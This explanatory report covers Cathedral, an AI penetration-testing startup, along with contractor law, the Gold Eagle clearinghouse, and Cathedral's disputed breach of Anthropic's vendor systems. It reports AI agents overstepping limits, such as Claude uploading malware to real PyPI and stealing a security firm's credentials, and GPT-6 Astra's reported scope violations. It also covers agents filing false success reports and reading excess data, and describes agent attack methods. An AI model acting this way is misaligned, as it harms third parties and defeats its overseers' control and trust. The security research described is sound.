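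The official also said that the administration was working with Cathedral to war-game AI-related conflicts. People familiar with the matter said that Kliger, as chief data officer, had taken part in similar government exercises on what would happen if a foreign power got hold of research from Silicon Valley's leading AI labs. His company then tested one of those labs. It isn't clear whether the government pays for Cathedral's help with the war games or whether that help is part of one of the three contracts.

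### What a contractor may do in an offensive operation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law, makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorization. It covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, which is true of almost anything online, and it has no exception for a company retaliating against an attacker. It does exempt lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but a company can't claim that exemption on its own initiative.

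Security researchers have had some protection of a different kind since May 2022, when the Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should decline charges under the act for good-faith security research. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, stresses that any administration can change the policy, that it doesn't stop private lawsuits, and that state computer-crime laws still apply. The policy covers people who look for flaws so that someone can fix them, so it would not help a company that broke into a Chinese network to spy on it or shut it down.

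The president can approve an offensive military cyber operation or delegate the decision to the defense secretary through a process set up by NSPM-13, a classified 2018 order. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, normally carries out the operation. A covert action, in which the US intends to hide its role, needs a written finding from the president, and the administration has to report it to the intelligence committees in Congress. A government contract can pay for a company's part in an operation, but the official who signs the contract can't authorize the operation itself.

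Federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" functions, such as commanding troops or directing intelligence operations, for government personnel. A 2010 Pentagon instruction on dividing work among troops, civilian staff and contractors puts the use of disruptive or destructive combat capabilities in that category, and specifically includes offensive cyber operations. Contractors can still look for vulnerabilities, write the code that exploits them, run the servers and train the people who will carry out the attack.

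AI agents make the line harder to draw, a problem that arose after the 2010 instruction was written. With an ordinary hacking tool, a military operator chooses the target and enters the commands, whereas an agent chooses its own next step, perhaps hundreds of times. If Cathedral's engineers built the agent, ran it in the company's data center and adjusted it when it got stuck, the officer who approved the target would formally be in charge, but most of the operation would happen at Cathedral.

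Private engineers may already be working close to that line. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic staff embedded in the agency. If the report is right, a far larger AI company is already doing some of the work Cathedral wants, and Cathedral's plan is less unusual than it sounded in July.

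### Gold Eagle

On 14 July, eight days before Reuters published Cathedral's name, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. TNW linked Gold Eagle to Cathedral, writing that the company was "positioning itself" to benefit from the priority the administration was giving AI-driven cyber defense.

Gold Eagle is meant to deal with a side effect of AI. Models can now find flaws in software in very large numbers, and several organizations may scan the same code and report the same flaw while other code goes unchecked. Trump ordered the clearinghouse in an executive order of 2 June. The Treasury leads it, with support from the Pentagon and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending civilian government networks. As officials described it in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse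 for cyber vulnerabilities*, it works roughly like this:

1. Companies and agencies send in the vulnerabilities they have found, through a platform built with help from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
2. The clearinghouse removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which are the most urgent and work on fixes.
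4. Selected flaws go to VINCE, an existing system in which the people who find flaws and the vendors who must fix them can work together before anything becomes public.

Taking part is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the program as coordinating repairs without ordering companies to make them. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that outside experts thought the government was promising too much, though they saw some use in a shared list of what to fix first. The program also depended on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior White House official said in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

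Cathedral has no documented role in any of this. The White House (2026) announcement credits "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" but names none of them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and an official told The Record that Mythos would be used in the search for flaws. TNW's only evidence of a link to Cathedral was the timing and the shared subject. In October, Cathedral said that it had itself told the affected vendors about the flaws in their software, and Anthropic said that it had informed federal officials. Neither company is known to have used Gold Eagle.

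The clearinghouse exposes a conflict in Cathedral's reported plan. A clearinghouse works only if people report the flaws they find, whereas an offensive operation needs flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose Cathedral tests a bank and finds a flaw in software that thousands of other organizations use, including some in China. Its defensive customers would want the vendor told at once, but its offensive customer might pay a lot to keep the flaw secret. The government faces the same conflict and has a formal process for agencies to argue over whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. Cathedral would need its own rule, and it hasn't published one.

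K&L Gates thinks the choice of the Software Engineering Institute was deliberate because, as a federally funded research center, it has to stay independent and free of conflicts of interest, and it generally can't compete with private companies. Cathedral could report flaws to Gold Eagle like anyone else, but it would be an odd choice to handle the flaws that others report.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

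Kliger's best-known potential conflict of interest involves Anthropic, which Cathedral later tested. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using the technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

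The government sought and used Anthropic's models even after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was giving only to selected organizations because of its strong hacking abilities. In July, Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported that CISA was scanning the government's own software with it. Relations were still poor. In June the administration made Anthropic take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. A judge has since found the Pentagon's blacklisting illegal, according to a Gizmodo story that Yildirim links to.

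Jeans's sources, "multiple people familiar with the matter", said Kliger was involved in the legal fight but didn't say how. He might have helped decide the Pentagon's position or explained to its lawyers how the models worked. The dates don't make his role clear either, since he became chief data officer just after the formal declaration but was already working on AI at the Pentagon.

Even a modest role would have put him near unusual power. The dispute was over the terms of the military's use of a product, but the outcome affected the whole government. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that regulating by contract gives great power to the agency that negotiates the contract, and that the contract's terms become "the de facto policy of the administration".

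Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems about six months after Kliger apparently left the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the choice of target, though the test could look like the result of a grudge, and a company that wants military work could also gain from embarrassing a competitor. Anthropic was also a natural choice for more ordinary reasons: it has some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, it was running a bug bounty, and Kliger's war games had given him reason to worry about the labs. People familiar with the test said it was meant to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers.

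### The rules for former officials

Federal law lets officials leave to join or start companies that sell to the government, but it restricts what they can do as they prepare to leave and whom they can contact afterwards.

| Rule | What it forbids | Bearing on Kliger |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conflicts of interest | Officials working on a specific matter that affects their own finances, or those of an organization with which they are negotiating a job | Could apply if he was planning Cathedral while still at the Pentagon |
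| Lifetime ban | Former officials trying to influence the government, on someone else's behalf, over a particular contract, lawsuit or similar matter in which they played a substantial part | Probably covers the Anthropic litigation, if his part in it was substantial |
| Two-year ban | The same, for matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year | Could cover contracts that his office oversaw |
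| One-year cooling-off period | Former senior officials contacting their old department, on someone else's behalf, to seek official action | Lasts until April or July 2027, depending on when he left, if he counts as "senior" |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Disclosing competitors' bids, or the government's evaluations of them, before a contract is awarded; for some officials, taking pay for a year from a contractor whose contract of more than $10 million they handled | The first part applies to anything he saw; the second probably doesn't, since no such contract with Cathedral is known |

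Whether Kliger counts as senior depends mostly on his salary. The threshold is a little under $200,000 a year in basic pay. A department's chief data officer could well have earned that much, but Kliger's pay and the terms of his appointment aren't public.

The three bans on contacts restrict what a former official says to the government, but he can still own the company, run it and advise his colleagues. If Kliger can't call the Pentagon about a contract, Stein may be able to. (A 2017 law puts stricter limits on some former senior Pentagon officials, including on behind-the-scenes help with lobbying, so it could restrict Kliger further if it applies to him.) The lifetime ban covers only particular matters, so it wouldn't apply to a contract that the Pentagon first thought of after Kliger left, even if he knew the program and the people running it. It usually wouldn't cover the war games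 he took part in either, because they concerned a general danger rather than a dispute or deal with a named company.

The cooling-off period covers only the former official's own department, and the ethics rules treat some parts of the Pentagon as separate departments for this purpose. Whether it restricted Kliger therefore depends on the identity of Cathedral's three agencies, which are unnamed. If all three are civilian, he could have pitched to each of them himself without violating the rule, but if one is the office where he worked, he may have had to stay out of the discussions with it.

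It is harder to judge how the lifetime ban applies to work involving Anthropic. Cathedral's draft report on Anthropic's security circulated inside the government while relations between the government and Anthropic were still tense. If Kliger had given the draft to officials to influence a case he had worked on, the ban could apply. But the case was about limits on military use and the report was about weaknesses in business software, so the two may not be connected closely enough for the ban to cover it. It is also not known who circulated the draft.

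Contracting officials can exclude a company that has gained an unfair advantage from a former official's inside knowledge, even if no one has broken a criminal law. Losing bidders can also complain about such an advantage to the Government Accountability Office. Kliger dealt with the leading AI companies as chief data officer, so he may know things about their prices or plans that other bidders don't.

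Press accounts of Cathedral don't mention whether Kliger recused himself from anything at the Pentagon, received a waiver or asked for ethics advice before he left. That doesn't suggest he broke a rule, since agencies often handle recusals internally and never announce them. It would be more useful to know when the founders started planning the company. Vanity Fair reported the fundraising by June, so if Kliger left in April, they either moved very fast or began while he was still in office. Talks with his future co-founders would not by themselves have been illegal. The legal question would be whether he kept working on specific matters that could affect the new company.

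### Selling back to the government

TNW criticized DOGE alumni for "converting government access into venture capital" and for selling services to a government they had just reshaped. The second criticism is more serious because it holds even if everybody follows the rules. An agency that has lost its own specialists has to pay somebody else to do their work, and the people who pushed for the cuts are then well placed to sell it. CISA, which does the kind of work that Cathedral sells, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The criticism applies directly to Cathedral's founders, since Farritor oversaw cuts at the General Services Administration, but it isn't known whether any of the four had a part in the losses at CISA.

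The reply to conflict-of-interest concerns is that the government needs people who know its systems. Many of those systems are old and badly documented, and a company that has never worked with them can spend months learning what a former insider already knows. Selling to the Pentagon is also slow and confusing for newcomers, which favors the large contractors that have done it for decades. Kliger says he gave up a seven-figure salary to join the government, and fewer engineers would do that if doing so shut them out of their field afterwards. The administration has been encouraging such businesses. Jeans notes that the Pentagon and its Office of Strategic Capital, which helps finance companies in fields the military cares about, have become more active partners for startups.

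The reply is most convincing for Kliger, whose time at the Pentagon could help Cathedral build something the military will adopt. It is less convincing for Elez, whose best-documented government work lasted ten days. Knowing how an agency buys software is also different from knowing how to defend the agency. Method Security's founders are former government cyber operators, so they have more of the inside experience that the argument is about.

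Jeans also raised the risk that a company this close to one administration could lose work under the next, and that a House or Senate under Democratic control could investigate its contracts. Winning work through open competition would give Cathedral some protection against both that risk and the charge of favoritism, since it could show that it had beaten other bidders. It isn't publicly known whether anyone else could bid for the work that the three agencies gave to Cathedral.

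## How do AI agents test a company's defenses, and what is known of Cathedral's method?

Cathedral has not published an account of how its agents work. However, an authorized test follows much the same steps whoever runs it, and there is good public evidence on how agents change those steps. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents test the same live network of about 8,000 machines at a large research university. They paid each professional $2,000 for about ten hours' work. They also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one language model supervises helper agents and assigns them tasks, and a separate component checks the helpers' findings.

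### From scope to retest

Before a test starts, the client and the tester agree in writing which systems the tester may attack, which methods are off limits, when the work will happen and whom to call if something breaks. The university's rules allowed the testers to attack 12 sections of its network and banned phishing and anything likely to destroy data or knock a service offline. Outside vendors and cloud providers were out of scope.

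Written rules are enough for most human testers, who know that breaking them could end their careers. An AI agent may treat a rule as an obstacle to get around, or not realize it has left the permitted area. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an evaluation, authorized by Anthropic, in which Claude created an email address, registered an account and uploaded malware to PyPI, the real public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, where Claude's code stole credentials and used them to move further into the network.

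The limits therefore have to be built into the equipment as well as the instructions. The simplest precaution is to run the agent on a machine that can reach only the addresses in scope. At the university, a researcher also watched each agent throughout while an IT staff member watched the network, and the team could end the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut the connection. No agent left the scope, but those agents were much weaker than current ones, and better models have not removed the problem. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post for a security vendor, Gooding reports that independent tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

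Next, the tester maps the systems to find out which machines are running, what software is on them, which accounts exist and what connects to what. Testers had automated much of this long before language models arrived, but agents can also follow up on the results. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately gave it to a helper and carried on. It had as many as eight helpers running at once, though the average was under three. By contrast, one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server that other people reported, but never went back to it. Scanning quickly also carries a risk, because a large scan can overload a working service much as a deliberate attack would.

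The tester then checks each suspected flaw, and an agent that does this badly can waste a lot of other people's time. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because a server had answered with the standard code for "OK". The logins had failed, and the server was sending it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have seen at once. A false report takes an agent almost no effort to produce, but someone at the client has to investigate it, and if half the reports are wrong, the staff may start ignoring the rest.

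Working through text instead of a screen sometimes helped ARTEMIS. Modern browsers wouldn't load one old server because its encryption was outdated, so the professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS got in.

Many flaws are minor on their own but can be serious in combination. Suppose a former contractor's account still works, the account can search the company's chat history, and someone once pasted the payroll password into a chat. Together, these expose everyone's salary. The best professionals in the study were better at going deeper after a first success than ARTEMIS, which tended to submit what it had and move on. For example, 80% of the professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control tool, while ARTEMIS missed this serious flaw and reported some smaller setup mistakes in the same tool. Given hints, it found that flaw and three others that it had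 missed and people had found. It could evidently do the technical work but was bad at spotting where to look.

Combining flaws also takes the tester closer to real data, so the client should decide beforehand how close is close enough. A person who reaches the payroll system can prove it with a picture of the menu. An agent works out its next step by reading what it finds, so it may go through hundreds of salaries or private messages in case one contains something useful. All of that text passes through the model, and if the model runs on an AI company's servers, the data has gone there too. A good contract says what an agent may open, where copies may go and when the tester must delete them. (According to 凤凰网, Cathedral says that it kept its access to Anthropic's data to an absolute minimum.)

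The report should give the client enough detail to reproduce each flaw, an estimate of its severity and a full record of what the tester did. Agents should document their work better than people do, since software can record every command automatically, but the tester still has to keep the logs and hand them over. In an open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signers asked AI developers to make sure that autonomous systems remain traceable, as Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*.

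Security flaws take longer to fix than to find. An agent can suggest a repair, but a person should decide whether to install it, since a change that fixes a flaw may also break the billing system. If the flaw is in a vendor's product, the client may have to switch it off and wait for a fix, as Anthropic did with the business software that Cathedral had exploited. Cheap agents could leave a company with more known flaws and no more people to fix them.

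Finally, the tester attacks again to see whether the fixes work. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the page for its cyber defense program, describes the whole process as a loop of "inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate, and prove". Agents may help most at the end of that loop, because a company that could afford a human test once a year might be able to have agents repeat one every week. But agents do different things on different runs, so one failed attack doesn't prove that a fix works. The tester should repeat the exact steps that worked before, and then have the agents try several times to get around the fix.

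### Agents against professionals

Lin and colleagues gave each person and agent a total score for the flaws they found:

$$S = \sum_i (D_i + E_i + W_i)$$

For each flaw, *D* is how hard it was to detect and *E* is how hard it was to exploit. *W* is its severity, from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. A tester gained all of *E* for exploiting a flaw but lost a fifth of *E* for confirming it without exploiting it.

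| Tester | Reports | Share valid | Score | Place out of 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 | About $60 (average US salary) |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 | $18 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 | Not given |

The 15 places leave out three other agents that found nothing. Two of those refused the task and one stalled while mapping the network.

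The score rewards technical difficulty, which matters less to a client than the damage a flaw could do, but ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone. Its false reports were a weakness, since eight of the ten professionals submitted none.

The paper's abstract compares agents at $18 an hour with professionals at $60. This comparison is easy to misread because the $18 version came seventh, and almost half of its reports were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither agent figure includes the cost of the people who watched the agents, but the $60 is a tester's salary, and a testing firm would charge its clients more.

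The software around a model, often called a scaffold, greatly affected the results. GPT-5 beat half the professionals inside ARTEMIS but only two inside Codex, which marked the task complete in under 20 minutes. GPT-5 came last inside a third system, CyAgent.

Ten hours is short for a test of this kind, which usually takes one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the study and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The study used only one network and ten people, too few for firm statistics. Its age is now a bigger problem, because the models date from 2025 and the error rates and prices are probably out of date. The need to check reports and enforce scope still applies.

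### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published a test of much newer agents on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models were tested on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built. In April, another test had produced the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

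The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts, for corporate work, management, and research and development. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and AISI gave them no further guidance. They had to form ideas about the defenses, design experiments to test those ideas, combine what they learned from different systems, and build or repair their own tools. ARTEMIS had been weak at this kind of sustained work.

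| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds. (Twelve successes out of twelve are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence, but the contrast with the older model is too large to be luck.)

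The most important caveat is that the network had no security staff and no AI system to respond to an intrusion, only automatic protection on its machines. A real security team might notice a 15-hour attack and stop it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that this could matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the evaluation's short network-attack exercises but managed only 52% in the evasion exercises, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

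A mistake in the router's setup also gave the models an advantage AISI hadn't intended. They could pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the ones that faced outward. The result is stronger evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about how they would get into one. The models also benefited because AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and because the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward.

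Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may be compatible with AISI's result despite the apparent contradiction, because Zero Energy was only partly hardened, with those protections off and the router misconfigured. The two evaluators also used different targets.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which hinder this kind of work in public use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because many of them had also met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A testing company's results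 may therefore depend partly on which models its suppliers let it use, and with what restrictions.

### Cathedral's own method

Only two things about Cathedral's method are on record. It uses AI agents, and its researchers will use OpenAI's models in the coming sprint.

The first comes from Cathedral's draft report on Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor Alex Stamos, who reviewed the draft, is known to have confirmed how much of the work the agents did. The claim that they needed under 12 hours is plausible, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, which may well have been a harder target, was only a few hours longer.

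That comparison also makes the 12 hours weaker evidence for Cathedral's own technology, since a general-purpose model can now do this sort of work without a specialist company's tools. But GPT-5 performed far better with ARTEMIS than with other scaffolds, and Cathedral may have built something similar for newer models. Neither measurement covers the kind of weakness Cathedral exploited, because outside vendors were out of scope at the university and Zero Energy had no cloud services.

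OpenAI said that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own teams and bring "differentiated expertise and approaches to finding weaknesses". Kliger described the arrangement as combining OpenAI's models and security expertise "with our research". Neither statement mentions a Cathedral product, though OpenAI may be getting the company's software as well as its researchers.

Cathedral has not disclosed:

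- Its own tools. It could have a scaffold of its own or use agents that anyone can buy.
- The models it used in October. They could have been OpenAI's, an open-weight model or even Anthropic's own Claude. It wouldn't necessarily have needed anything exotic: Yildirim mentions a hacker who reportedly used DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into more than 100 business websites, out of more than 1,200 targeted.
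- Its error rate, meaning how many of the flaws its agents report turn out to be false. It hasn't said how often they find nothing at all, either. The public record consists of one company that they got into.
- What people did. After the attempts on Anthropic's own software failed, someone or something decided to try other vendors' products. If that was a person, a human made perhaps the most important decision of the test.
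- How it counted the 12 hours, how many agents were running and what they cost. Eight agents working for 12 hours do 96 hours of work.
- How it keeps agents within scope, who watches them, and where the data they read is stored.

A client could itself measure the error rate of Cathedral's agents. It could plant flaws in a copy of its own systems, run the agents on the copy, and count how many of the flaws they found and how many of their other reports were false.

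## What happened when Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems, and did it keep to the rules?

Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral's researchers got into some of Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, through flaws in other vendors' software. They disagree about how quickly it happened, how much Cathedral disclosed and whether Anthropic's bug bounty allowed it. The work was probably outside the program's scope, although Anthropic's published terms are vaguer on this than the company suggests. Anthropic's accusation that Cathedral didn't disclose everything it did is more serious, but nobody outside the two companies can check it.

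### The order of events

Neither company has published a full timeline. Their statements suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, according to Anthropic.
2. They turned to business software that Anthropic gets from other vendors.
3. Cathedral's AI agents found paths to sensitive information in under 12 hours, according to its draft report.
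4. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had found. It says that it also told the vendors.
5. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access.

According to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, the vendors' names are not public. The article also reports that the agents automated the search for ways through the applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems.

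| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 12 hours | Several days |
| Systems reached | Internal systems, by way of third-party business software | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems |
| Data | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages | Includes business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records |
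| Untouched | Has not publicly claimed to have reached model weights or Claude users' conversations | Model weights, source code and Claude users' conversations |
| Who noticed first | Says that it notified Anthropic | Says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it |
| Rules | Worked within the program | Went out of scope and did not disclose the full extent of its activity |

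An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral's report arrived, and that Anthropic shut off the access "the same day", Tangermann reported. This doesn't establish that Anthropic noticed the intrusion first, because the spokesperson didn't specify which activity was flagged. The monitoring may have picked up only the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software and missed the access to its salary records. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert, in which case Anthropic may have stopped the intrusion without any help, or the day of Cathedral's report, in which case Cathedral may have kept its access for some time after the first alert.

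The bug bounty's rules may also have made Cathedral easier to spot than a real intruder. They require researchers to label their requests with their username, which helps staff tell a test from an attack. Neither company has said whether Cathedral followed this rule.

### Twelve hours and several days

Both times can be true. Cathedral's figure is how long its agents took to find paths to sensitive information, while Anthropic's includes the earlier failed attempts. Le Monde Informatique also concluded that the 12 hours covered only the successful phase.

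The two companies' accounts probably agree, although Wright makes them sound contradictory. In Wright, Logan Graham, Anthropic's security lead, answers the 12-hour figure by saying that the hack took "several days". But in the Anthropic statement that Yildirim describes, those days came before the researchers found their way in, and Graham was most likely giving a shorter version of the same account. The companies' accounts would conflict only if he meant that the route through the vendors had itself taken days.

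Suppose the failed attempts lasted between three and five days, around the clock. The 12 hours would then be between 9% and 14% of the whole effort:

$$\frac{12}{5 \times 24 + 12} \approx 9\%, \qquad \frac{12}{3 \times 24 + 12} \approx 14\%.$$

The shorter time is more useful to a company that wants to know how fast it must react once an attacker starts on a weak vendor. The longer time is a better estimate of how much work a break-in takes, since real attackers hit dead ends too. The dead ends may even have helped Cathedral, because days spent probing a company's login pages can reveal which vendors it uses. If that happened here, the 12-hour figure leaves out work that the break-in depended on.

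### What Cathedral could see

The two companies' lists of data barely overlap, but they don't contradict each other. Anthropic gave only examples, and chose the duller ones. One would expect to find salaries and job offers in a human resources system, and the meeting transcripts could have come from a sales tool that records calls.

It is less clear how much of this Cathedral read. Yildirim writes that the agents found "paths to" the information, and Le Monde Informatique describes it as potentially accessible. Wright says that Cathedral gained access to it. An agent could confirm that it was able to open a folder labeled "offers" without doing so, or it could open the folder and read what everyone earns. Either would support the claim in Cathedral's report, but reading the contents would intrude much more on Anthropic's staff.

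The Slack messages may be the most sensitive item. According to Le Monde Informatique, they included discussions of Anthropic's advanced AI models. If that's right, the intrusion reached further than "sales, human resources and IT" suggests, because people discuss unfinished research in chat long before they publish it. Anthropic's denial, as reported, covers source code, model weights and Claude users' conversations, but not staff conversations about research.

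### Anthropic's published terms

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs. The terms below date from 7 May 2026, and Anthropic may have changed them by October.

According to Wright, Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on multiple third-party vulnerabilities. No rule prohibits unusual approaches, and the terms allow researchers to chain vulnerabilities when they need to show what an attacker could achieve. The objection therefore depends on the vulnerabilities being third-party.

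The wording here mostly favors Anthropic. Under the terms, Anthropic presumes good faith from researchers who are "testing Anthropic's systems", and hiring software on another company's servers wouldn't naturally count as one. The terms also describe the program's purpose as finding vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code". That phrase is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic was explaining there why the program doesn't cover harmful answers from Claude, not distinguishing its own software from its vendors'.

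Cathedral could point to other parts of the terms. The twelve kinds of finding that Anthropic won't normally reward include phishing, denial-of-service attacks and physical break-ins, but not flaws in vendors' business software. Anthropic also offers a discretionary $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix in coordination with it, so it did expect some reports about other companies' software. But that rule is about payment, and it would also cover, for example, a faulty component from an outside supplier inside one of Anthropic's own products, so it is a weak justification for attacking a vendor. Anthropic's reading is the more natural one, unless its separate definition of "core" assets included a vendor's product.

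The terms give an email address for questions about whether planned research fits the policy. A good time for Cathedral to ask would have been when the attempts on Anthropic's own software failed and the researchers, or their agents, turned to the vendors. It isn't known whether anyone asked.

#### Rules about data

The program's limits on data are a bigger problem for Cathedral than the limits on scope. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as "minimally required" to prove it exists. They must avoid reading communications or other data unless they come across it by accident, and they may not download or keep any of it.

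These rules are a poor fit for AI agents, which read a lot as they work. An agent that opens a file of salaries while looking for sensitive information has not found it by accident. Cathedral has said that it kept its access to a minimum. That could be true by the standards of a professional test even if the access went beyond what these rules allow. A log of every file the agents opened would show whether they stayed within the rules, but neither company has released one.

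The terms do not ban AI agents. They let Anthropic dismiss false or theoretical reports written by AI, and they require a working demonstration of every flaw. They also forbid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", which many agents working at once could easily produce. Anthropic doesn't appear to have complained about Cathedral's traffic.

#### Rules about disclosure

Yildirim reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. The terms do require researchers to report any data they accidentally access. Anthropic most likely concluded that Cathedral's report was incomplete from its own records or the vendors'.

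How much the omission matters depends on what Cathedral left out. A report on thousands of automated steps has to leave out most of them, and Cathedral might have omitted the failed attempts because they found nothing. Leaving out a system that its agents entered or data that they copied would be far worse, because Anthropic could not then be sure what it needed to repair or whose private information Cathedral held. Anthropic has not said publicly what was missing, so the accusation deserves less weight than its seriousness might suggest.

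In the terms, Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell third parties or the public about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may. Cathedral's draft report reached government officials and the Washington Post. It isn't publicly known who passed it on or whether Anthropic had agreed. Telling the vendors was less of a problem, since Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other organizations about similar flaws in their own services.

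#### Cathedral's answer

Cathedral says it did the research within Anthropic's program and gave its results to Anthropic and the vendors, Le Monde Informatique reported. This answers the general charge of bad behavior, but not Graham's specific point about vendors' software. Cathedral doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the charge of incomplete disclosure.

Anthropic also decides whether researchers followed its rules. Its terms give it "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to sue covers only researchers who, in its "sole determination", followed the policy. Its statement that Cathedral went out of scope therefore settles the question within the program, but it isn't a neutral finding. Anthropic does not appear to have threatened legal action.

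### Permission from the vendors

A bug bounty protects researchers by giving them the authorization that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. Anthropic can authorize access to its own computers, but business software usually runs on the vendor's computers.

Suppose Anthropic keeps its job offers in a hiring product, on servers that also hold the records of thousands of other employers. An Anthropic recruiter might make a page of offers visible to anyone with the link. Anthropic controls that setting and the data behind it, so it could reasonably invite strangers to look for such mistakes (though its contract with the vendor might forbid this). The flaw might instead be in the vendor's code, allowing any visitor to read any customer's records. To test for that, a researcher has to attack the vendor's product on the vendor's machines, where a mistake could expose another employer's files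 or take the service down for everyone, so only the vendor can permit it.

Cathedral appears to have used vulnerabilities in the software itself rather than bad settings chosen by Anthropic. The public accounts describe such vulnerabilities, and Cathedral would have had less reason to contact the vendors if the settings had been the problem.

Many large vendors run their own bug bounties, so Cathedral may have had some permission from them. These programs usually tell researchers to test only their own accounts, which would rule out using Anthropic's. Without the vendors' names, nobody can look up the terms.

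#### Criminal charges

Federal charges look unlikely. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research applies even if the computer's owner hasn't given permission. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that kind of product, or its users, safer.

Reporting the flaws to the vendors would count in Cathedral's favor, but reading more private data than it needed would count against it. The test reportedly aimed to draw attention to AI developers' security problems, which probably fits the policy because publicity can lead companies to fix them. Using the results mainly to win customers would fit less well. In practice, the administration also has little reason to prosecute Cathedral, since its agencies reportedly have contracts with the company.

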